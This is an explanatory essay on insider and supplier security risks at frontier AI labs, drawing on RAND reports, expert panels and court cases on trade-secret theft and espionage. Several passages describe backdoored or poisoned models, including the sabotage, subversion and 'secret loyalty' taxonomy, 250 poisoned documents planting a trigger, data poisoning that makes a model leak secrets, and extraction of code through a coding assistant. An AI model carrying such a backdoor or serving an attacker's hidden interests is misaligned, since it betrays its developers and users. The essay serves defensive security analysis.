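# Insider and Supplier Risk at Frontier AI Labs: Security Beyond the Model Weights

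## What a frontier AI lab protects, and whom it trusts

Frontier AI labs build the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab can come to harm through people and firms it has let in: its employees, contractors who help train its models, outsiders who test them, and businesses that sell it data, software and computing power. Insider risk comes from people with authorised access, while supplier or supply-chain risk comes through other firms. Banks, armies and governments have long dealt with both. AI labs now hold things that foreign governments want, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, compares the threats they face with those facing defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

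### What a lab makes and has to protect

A lab's main product is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces an answer piece by piece. Its behaviour comes from training, in which computers work through an enormous quantity of data and adjust billions of numbers until the function predicts that data well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with the file that holds them and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American non-profit research organisation, supplies much of this subject's vocabulary. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief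 also needs the model's architecture, the layout in which the numbers sit, but might be able to infer that from the file.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes network designs, ways of cleaning data, methods for turning a raw model into a useful assistant, and techniques that make a finished model faster or improve its answers. It excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A stolen insight does not come with a working model and is of little direct use to someone without computing power, data and engineers, but someone who has those can apply it to every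 model they build afterward.

Labs also use unreleased models in their own work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that employees or contractors with privileged access may misuse these models as well as steal them, and that the models make older insider threats worse by giving powerful tools to anyone with a login. For example, an engineer could use an unreleased model to look for flaws in a bank's software without copying any files.

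Much of a lab's training data comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so the lab has little exclusive control over it. But the examples and ratings that people produce specifically for the lab are private, as are users' conversations.

A model is also worth little if it does not do what its developer intended. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. The weights, the training data and the computers that handle both can all lose integrity, and so can the written instructions that a lab places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Someone who edits those instructions can change the model's behaviour for every user without touching the weights.

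A lab also has ordinary business secrets to protect, such as prices, costs, weaknesses and plans. Personnel records need protection because they show who works on what, what they earn and where they live, which can help someone find an employee to bribe or threaten.

### Theft, unauthorised use and tampering

Theft takes a copy out of the lab but leaves the original, so the lab may not notice, and it has no reliable way to get the copy back. Unauthorised use is running a model or reading a file for a purpose the lab never approved, without removing or changing anything. Tampering alters the model or data itself. A control against one of these may do nothing about the others. A limit on how much data can leave the network might stop the theft of a weights file, which can run to terabytes, but it would not catch an employee misusing a model inside the building or slipping bad examples into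 its training data.

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it work for somebody else. Sabotage is usually noticeable because developers save copies of the weights throughout training and test them, so a sudden drop in performance stands out. Subversion can be harder to notice, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or setting, and then does something harmful such as writing insecure code. The worst case they describe is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues an attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. They judge that current models aren't capable of this, but that models may be in the near future.

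In information security terms, theft breaks confidentiality and tampering breaks integrity. The third traditional property is availability, meaning that the service stays up. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives protect availability fairly well, since an outage immediately costs a lab money. Both theft and tampering are easier for insiders. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on hidden backdoors, notes that insiders already have credentials and know the systems, whereas an outsider would first have to break in.

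### The people around a model, from data to daily use

Labs train models on text that they copy from the public web or buy, and they run software filters to remove what they do not want. A lab trusts the data engineers who write those filters and, in a weaker sense, everyone who publishes on the web. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. Someone who has read the filter code can predict much better than an outsider whether such documents will get past the filters.

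Training comes next. Researchers design the main pre-training run, and engineers write the code and keep the processors working, often in data centres where a cloud provider's technicians and guards control entry. This produces a raw model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, people, many of them data-labelling contractors, write example answers and rate the model's attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights accordingly. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), by a former head of Britain's infrastructure protection agency and an AI researcher, describes the people who do such work as mostly poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". Its only source for this is a January 2023 news report about workers in Kenya, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole trade. But these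 workers do have access to post-training data. Because most of that data is private, Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it, and they suspect that labs check it less carefully than data from the web.

The lab's own staff test the model before release, and so do evaluators, who are outside people or organisations that examine its abilities or safety, often with special access. Evaluators can also acquire dangerous material through their work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. To do it responsibly, the company would have had to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A collection of such flaws would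 make an evaluator a target for theft even if it had no access to a model.

Customers usually use a released model through an interface that sends them answers while the weights stay with the lab. RAND also considers on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model and its administrators become additional people who might copy it. The lab also relies on engineers who run the service, IT staff who issue laptops and reset passwords, and software suppliers whose code runs inside its systems. Receptionists, cleaners and repair crews don't work with the model, but they have badges that let them into the building. For a lab that wants more than basic protection, RAND advises monitoring and securing the full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

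### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, who has authorised access and could do harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's security adviser, reserved it for people who exploit their legitimate access or intend to. NPSA then widened it to include everyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses nearly the same wording and gives a contractor, a custodian and a repair person as examples. Martin and Mercer keep to the narrow sense, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust. *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, a digest of Martin's textbook by the British security research centre CREST, accepts both uses and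 advises writers to say which they mean. The wider definition is more useful for planning because a lab cannot know in advance who will misuse their access. It also covers former staff, who keep their knowledge of the lab when they leave.

An insider who exposes a lab's training code may be malicious, coerced, deceived or careless. A malicious insider sells the code, or gives it away over a grievance or a belief, and may have taken the job in order to do so. A coerced insider hands it over knowing it is wrong, because someone has threatened to reveal a secret or hurt a relative. A deceived insider thinks the request came from a colleague. A careless insider mistypes an email address or pastes the code into a chatbot that the lab has not approved. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide of September 2026 also covers the use of unapproved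 chatbots. Among careless insiders, CISA separates those who know the rules and ignore them from those who make mistakes, and *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* adds those who break rules with good intentions.

Martin and Mercer distinguish insiders partly by how deliberately they act and how much an outsider steers them. Outsiders steer both coerced and deceived insiders, but only the coerced ones know it. Malicious insiders may act alone or for someone else, and Martin and Mercer expect the greatest harm from those recruited and directed by a capable outside power. In practice, an insider can move from one category to another without deciding to. For example, an engineer who is deceived into taking a fee for seemingly harmless consulting is then coerced if the client threatens to tell the lab about it.

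Different kinds of insider need different remedies, as NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* also stresses. The prospect of getting caught may deter a thief, but it does little for someone under threat, who needs a safe person to tell, and nothing for someone who does not know that anything is wrong. Seniority is a poor guide to who needs watching. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who work directly on training data and weights and attract less notice.

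### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

A lab can judge whether its security is good enough only if it specifies which attackers it needs to stop. RAND grades attacks on a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Grade | Roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
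| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

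The grades describe operations, so a skilled hacking group on a low-priority job counts as OC2. At the top of the scale, the threat is greater than the budgets suggest, because a state can also use legal cover, intercepted communications and equipment it bought long ago.

Each security level from SL1 to SL5 corresponds to the grade with the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, and one at SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying a system there "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. RAND gives example measures for each level, including multifactor authentication at SL1, keeping the weights on servers and off people's own devices at SL2, a programme against insider threats at SL3, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave at SL4. It offers these as a starting point, not a complete standard.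 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the scale to algorithmic insights as ISL1 to ISL5, and note that a lab might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

RAND's OC3 category includes both insiders and syndicates with ten people and a million dollars. RAND acknowledges that insiders have far fewer resources and less expertise, but a senior researcher already has access that a syndicate may spend months and most of its budget trying to gain. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The defences partly overlap, since controls on employees also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, but each threat also needs measures of its own, so SL3 includes both sets.

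A lab at SL2 has no grounds for claiming to be safe from its own staff, because RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. SL3 is meant to protect against an employee who has a grievance or a private buyer. When a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee and directs the theft, its people and money support the operation, so by RAND's definitions the threat belongs at OC4 or OC5, beyond what SL3 is meant to stop.

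### Measures before trust, during it and underneath it

Martin and Mercer use a simple model of personnel security with three interlocking categories. Pre-trust measures, such as pre-employment screening, come before an organisation decides to trust someone. In-trust measures apply once the person has access. They include continuous monitoring and aftercare, which pay attention to how people are doing as well as what they do. Foundations are "cross-cutting capabilities that underpin the whole system", such as governance and culture. In a lab, these would include a named executive who answers for insider risk and a workplace where people feel able to report a worry about a colleague. Martin and Mercer are interested in extending the model to AI systems that act as insiders, but Martin first developed it for human staff.

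Most known insiders turned harmful after they were hired, so hiring checks alone will miss people who had no bad intentions at the time. It is less certain how well the other measures work. Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security, and they concede that many of its practices rest on limited evidence.

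## Why protecting the model weights is not enough

If the evidence for personnel security is thin, a lab might prefer to focus on protecting the model weights, the one asset it can confine to a few servers. RAND concentrated on the weights in 2024 because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, and because they are easier to guard than most related assets. The weights can take up terabytes, which makes them hard to copy unnoticed, and most people who use a model never need access to the whole file. The model's architecture is harder to protect because it is much smaller, many researchers and engineers have to know it, and it can leave a lab "in the mind of an engineer".

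RAND therefore chose its subject partly by what a lab can protect well, and it acknowledged that architecture, training data, source code and tampering matter too. An asset that is hard to protect may still be worth stealing. The argument for wider security starts there and runs in four steps:

1. A lab holds several valuable assets besides the weights.
2. People the lab trusts can take, misuse or alter each of them without copying the weights.
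3. Attackers choose the cheapest route to what they want.
4. Security therefore has to cover everyone with trusted access, whether or not they can reach the weights.

### How well the steps hold up

Labs have other assets besides model weights, from training methods to users' conversations, but their value varies a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge an insight's value to a thief partly by how easily it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful, which may be weeks or years. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings in post-training. A thief who stole this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

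People can do harm with each asset without obtaining the weights, though different people can reach different assets. A researcher can explain a training method over dinner, an engineer can misuse an unreleased model, and a labelling contractor can poison data. A contractor who sees one batch of training examples can damage that batch but learns little about how the lab builds its models. Software can also give people access they should not have. If an AI coding assistant has read a lab's whole codebase, its suggestions to a junior programmer may contain code from a project the programmer cannot open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 2025 researchers showed attackers could use GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant to extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects.

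Past attacks give some support to the claim about cheap routes. Attackers reached the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning supplier, and others entered the US government's personnel office with credentials stolen from a subcontractor. Prices also support the claim. Talking to a researcher at a conference costs little more than the ticket. By comparison, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that a previously unknown software flaw sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform.

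But an attack does not cost every attacker the same. RAND notes that a state with existing hacking tools and staff pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of developing them, so a direct attack on the weights may look cheap to it. Some cheap routes also avoid trusted people, so vetting staff would not prevent them. In distillation, for example, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect as an ordinary customer. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out what makes it so capable. If labs guard their weights better, more attackers will plausibly target their staff and suppliers, but neither RAND nor Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measured how often attackers change routes when a lab closes one.

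A lab should consider everyone it trusts, but it need not treat them all alike. For a caterer, it may be enough to know which doors their badge opens. The lab must also still protect the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add their security levels for insights on top of RAND's levels for weights.

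### Two terabytes or a few sentences

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief who sends it out at 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, needs about 44 hours. The central idea of a new training method might fit into 500 characters of plain text. That is 4,000 bits, one four-billionth the size of the weights, and sending it over the same connection would take 40 millionths of a second.

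A valuable secret can be very small. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and said that thieves may already be succeeding (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking for government help against industrial espionage and gave no example, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a valuation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, someone could have given away the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in a phone call.

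The calculation can make the weights look safer than they are. At 10 gigabits a second, a speed common inside data centres, the same file takes 27 minutes. A thief who can plug in a portable drive does not need the network. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which loses some quality, cuts the 44-hour transfer to 11 hours. The file's size protects the weights only if the lab limits how fast data can leave and somebody notices a long transfer.

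Some insights are too large for a thief to memorise, such as the code for a complete training system, which may run to tens of thousands of lines. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, which takes a sixth of a second to send. A control designed to detect huge transfers would miss it.

Secrets much shorter than model weights can leak through channels that are too slow for the weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers walked through 46 companies in eight countries and tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. These were ordinary companies, and the experiment did not test whether a visitor could understand AI research from a glance at a screen. Recording devices capture more than a visitor can read in passing. In 1945 the Soviet Union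 gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. Labs now have the same worry. An OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room and has pleaded not guilty.

A few sentences describing a lab's idea can save a rival from searching in the wrong place, and so can a list of what the lab tried without success. The sentences are rarely all a rival needs, because making an idea work can take months of engineering and the thief may not know which of the lab's many ideas matters.

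### From 38 attack vectors to 44

An attack vector is a single technique that helps an attacker reach a target, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Real operations usually combine several. In 2024, RAND listed 38 vectors for stealing weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

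In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a list of 44 vectors for stealing insights, in the same nine categories. They mark six as new:

- drawing secrets out of people through seemingly innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation;
- obtaining knowledge from former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
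- placing cameras or microphones inside it;
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a place where the attacker can collect them.

Five of the six depend on what people say, remember or leave in view. The sixth, data poisoning, is the most speculative. Security staff at frontier labs told the researchers that they worry about it, and an Anthropic experiment showed that a hidden trigger can survive standard safety training. However, the model in that experiment inserted flaws into code and did not leak secrets.

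| Category of attack | Vectors in 2024 | Vectors in 2026 | Example from the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the lab has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | Finding a password or access key that someone left exposed |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 2 | Obtaining a secret key on which a security system relies |
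| Bypassing access controls | 3 | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of a document |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Getting secrets from a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Elicitation, bribery or seduction |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Listening through a hidden microphone |
| Physical access to systems | 7 | 9 | Taking a laptop from a hotel room |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Setting up a false company as a supplier |
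| Total | 38 | 44 | |

Only 30 of the original 38 vectors reappear in the new list of 44 under the same or a similar name, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as the old list with six additions. Eight are missing, including password guessing and distillation. Eight others, including seduction, leaks through coding assistants and false supplier companies, are not marked as new, though some of these may have been part of broader entries in 2024. The rise from 38 to 44 therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous the world has become, or how much harder insights are to protect.

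The four categories closest to conventional hacking shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the category that includes surveillance grew from three to nine. Surveillance is of little use for stealing terabytes of model weights, except as a step toward something else, but overhearing one meeting may be enough to steal an idea.

### What 20 experts thought

To judge which attacks are realistic, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants answered yes or no to whether each grade of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, compared the scores for attack and defence, and adjusted their proposed security levels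 where protection looked too weak or stronger than necessary.

Human intelligence was the participants' main concern. They worried about spies and about employees who unknowingly reveal information in conference talks or casual conversation. Even at OC1, RAND's amateur grade, they considered it feasible to use exposed credentials, find misconfigured systems, exploit former employees, trick current staff and compromise third-party software. Such attacks work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, and some, such as asking a former colleague about their old work, require no hacking skill. The participants thought amateurs and lone professionals would find it much harder to tamper with hardware, because they seldom have access to factories or deliveries.

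The panel's judgments are useful evidence of what specialists fear, but the panel was small and its members came mostly from security. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so few could say from experience which insights would help a rival. Members' backgrounds also clearly affected some judgments. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost.

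Yes-or-no answers also lose information. If 16 of 20 people call an attack feasible, the result shows broad agreement, but not how likely the attack is to succeed, how often anyone tries it, or how much damage it does. RAND's 2024 scores came from experts who estimated feasibility on a five-point scale and revised their estimates over several rounds, so a 4 in one study may not mean the same as a 4 in the other. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the 2024 method but do not say whether they kept this assumption. If they did, their ratings overstate the danger to a lab with better security.

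Outsiders cannot check the numbers. The 2026 report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing secrets between teams and contains no scores. The workshop also took place 14 months before publication, which is a long time in AI.

The earlier study gives some support to the main finding. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for it, only two of whom specialized in insider threats, also generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The two studies share authors and an institution, so they are not fully independent. Together, they give a lab good reason to include people and ordinary mistakes on its list of threats, but they do not provide a precise ranking or a basis for deciding how much to spend on each threat.

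### Only the weights work at once

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a thief can run stolen weights immediately but must still build a model to use a stolen insight. This is a good reason to secure the weights first and, in many labs, more strictly than the insights.

A stolen model loses value as others catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with those that labs keep to themselves, using Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models had trailed by four months on average. On that measure, someone who stole a newly released frontier model would be about four months ahead of someone who waited for a free equivalent. The lead could be longer for an unreleased model, and four months may be enough to do serious harm with a dangerous one. By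 contrast, a stolen research insight can stay useful for several generations of models.

The objection also applies only to theft, not to tampering or unauthorised use.

### Ideas spread anyway

The four-month gap supports another objection, that labs cannot keep their methods secret for long. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and rivals make the same discoveries independently. *Are open models catching up*, from the AI industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeated cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and others identify its main advances, reverse-engineer them and catch up, and it states that "nothing stays secret forever." *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, released in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched several of its benchmark results with R1 about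 4.3 months later.

This objection is strong for some insights. Users could see that o1-preview worked through problems before answering, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders easily notice. There is little point in paying to hide something that a product will reveal in a few weeks. But a subtle improvement in training may leave no visible sign, so a lab could keep it secret for much longer.

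The speed at which rivals catch up is weaker evidence against better security than it seems, because it shows when a rival reached a certain performance but not how. The rival may have rediscovered the method, hired someone who knew it, learned from the other model's answers or stolen it. Nobody has separated these causes. If theft and careless talk played a part, the gap is short partly because security was poor, so it cannot show that better security would be pointless. Even if every training method became public, labs would still need to prevent people from altering their models or leaking users' conversations.

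### An insight needs computing power

Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology help show how much the need for computing power limits who can use a stolen insight.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much several factors each contribute to a result. In simplified form, their equation is:

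performance = computing power + release period + developer + remainder

Performance is the model's mathematically adjusted score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The developer term represents a company's "secret sauce", whatever lets it get better results than others from the same computing power in the same period. Among the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90% of performance. The computing power used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while advances shared across the field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computing power.

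Among smaller models, by contrast, some developers used computing power up to 61 times more efficiently than others. A thief who wanted a cheap and fairly capable model might therefore gain a lot from another company's methods. But the developer term also includes good data, skilled engineers and help from stronger models, and an employee could not take all of these. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company, which suggests that even a developer with good methods does not benefit equally from them every time.

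Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. A transformer needed about 8 times less computing than an LSTM to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

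The estimate that computing needs halve every eight months describes progress at large scale, and small developers have gained much less. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale, but suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at that scale because they kept adding computing power and looked for ways to use it. If so, people with less computing power might find methods that suit them better.

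Both studies suggest that a person working alone could do little with a stolen frontier training method except sell it. The obvious buyers are a rival lab or a state with large data centres, and states are also the attackers best able to recruit or plant an insider. The objection is therefore right that fewer people could use a stolen method, but those who could are the most capable.

Companies with less computing power also have a motive to steal efficient methods, because they need to get more out of the computing they have to compete. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This gap is not evidence that either developer steals, and companies can become more efficient legally through their own research and hiring.

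DeepSeek needed a great deal of computing as well as good ideas, although it is often used, including by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, as an example of clever methods making up for limited computing. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

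### Secrecy slows research

Researchers make progress by comparing results, so a lab that divides them into closed groups will lose some of that progress. Teams may repeat each other's failures or miss a connection between two projects. Safety research can also suffer, because people who look for dangerous behaviour in a new model need access to it.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether strong security justified the expense and disruption in a particular organisation. Those who wanted it mostly accepted that it would be expensive and disruptive, and those who emphasised the disruption mostly accepted that the threat was real. According to the researchers, the two lowest security levels add little burden, the third brings noticeable restrictions, and the top two would change how a lab works.

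A lab can deal with some of the easiest attacks to carry out, by removing passwords from shared code and fixing badly configured servers, without stopping researchers from talking to each other. Deciding whether to hide one team's work from another is harder, because the lab needs to know which insights are worth the disruption.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on that. They advise a lab to consider whether an insight could enable harm, how soon others are likely to discover it, what competitors are doing, and how fast AI development should go. A technique that improves medical reasoning differs from one that makes weapons easier to build. When a general improvement spreads, the lab that developed it usually loses money, but people disagree about whether society is worse off. A lab could reasonably publish most of its methods, but it would still have to protect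 its weights, its users' conversations and the integrity of its models from people with access to them.

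## What known cases of misused access by staff show

The argument for securing people as well as files has so far rested largely on what experts consider feasible. Court records add accounts of what particular employees did, or what prosecutors and employers accuse them of doing. These accounts differ in strength. In the United States, a criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement of the grounds for a charge, and an indictment is a charge that a grand jury approves without hearing the defence. A civil lawsuit gives one side's version of a dispute. Only a trial tests the evidence from both sides. Juries have decided two of the cases most relevant to AI labs, one involving Google and one involving Twitter.

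### Google's AI secrets in a notes app

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the secrets in the case were model weights.

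According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Each document had a new name and format, so software that looks for known files would be less likely to recognise it. A rule against outside storage sites might not have blocked the uploads, because they went to another Google service. Nover reports in *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets* that Ding allegedly took more than 500 files and used them in his work with two companies in China, one that had recruited him and one that he founded.

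Ding began uploading files in May 2022, but Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when he uploaded more during a trip to China. According to prosecutors, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads in January 2024, more than a year and a half after they started. A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States, so he appeared to be at work there while he was in China.

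A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. Economic espionage does not require that the foreign government asked for the material or knew about it, so the verdict does not establish that Chinese intelligence recruited him.

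Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because Google had left them open to thousands of employees. The jury convicted him anyway, but the argument had a legal basis, since American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that gives all its staff access to everything makes theft easier and may also weaken its position in court.

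Blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts, including accounts on the company's own services, would probably have stopped this method. Ding could still have photographed his screen, though that would have been slow for hundreds of files. Google might also have caught him sooner by comparing his badge records with his login locations.

### Twitter users' details for a foreign government

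Ding's motive was business, but in the Twitter case, according to prosecutors, a government recruited people who already worked at the company. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media and public figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the service running. Both could look up users' private details, such as email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, though the FBI found that neither man needed this information for his job.

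In 2019, prosecutors charged former Twitter employees Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. They said a Saudi official gave Abouammo a luxury watch and that Abouammo later received $300,000. Alzabarah allegedly looked at the data of more than 6,000 users, including critics of the Saudi government, in about six months of 2015. Investigators could count those look-ups years later, so Twitter evidently kept a record of them, but either nobody was reading it or nobody recognised the pattern.

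Twitter learned of the problem from Western intelligence officials, who warned the company about Alzabarah in late 2015, the New York Times reported in 2018. Managers questioned him that December, put him on leave and escorted him from the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Abouammo had left Twitter months earlier. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI special agent Letitia Wu, dates the alleged offences from November 2014 to October 2018. Prosecutors said Abouammo gave FBI agents a false invoice in that final month to explain a payment. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and other offences, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years. Alzabarah did not stand trial with him.

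The most useful control would have been least privilege, giving each person only the access their task needs. An engineer who keeps servers running rarely needs a named user's phone number. When one does, the system could require a reason, and it could alert someone if one employee views hundreds of accounts. AI labs face the same risk with users' conversations, which can reveal more about a dissident than a phone number does.

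A lab that catches someone misusing access could also face the problem Twitter had with Alzabarah. Confronting him warned him that he was under suspicion, and Twitter had no power to keep him in the country.

### A recorder behind a television at OpenAI

A more recent case at OpenAI also involves a Saudi national, but the charge is much narrower. Abdulrahman Alfozan had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter or join meetings in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. His ordinary access covered the building and an internal AI assistant.

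Prosecutors allege the following sequence, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) assembles from the local US Attorney's press release of 13 October and reports on the complaint:

- From 17 August to 16 September 2026, Alfozan asked the assistant about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners.
- From 24 to 30 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build, install and hide a recorder and how to reach it remotely.
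- On or about 28 September, he hid a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of the room's television.
- On or about 30 September, OpenAI staff found it.
- On 5 October, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found his wallet and a similar device.

FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

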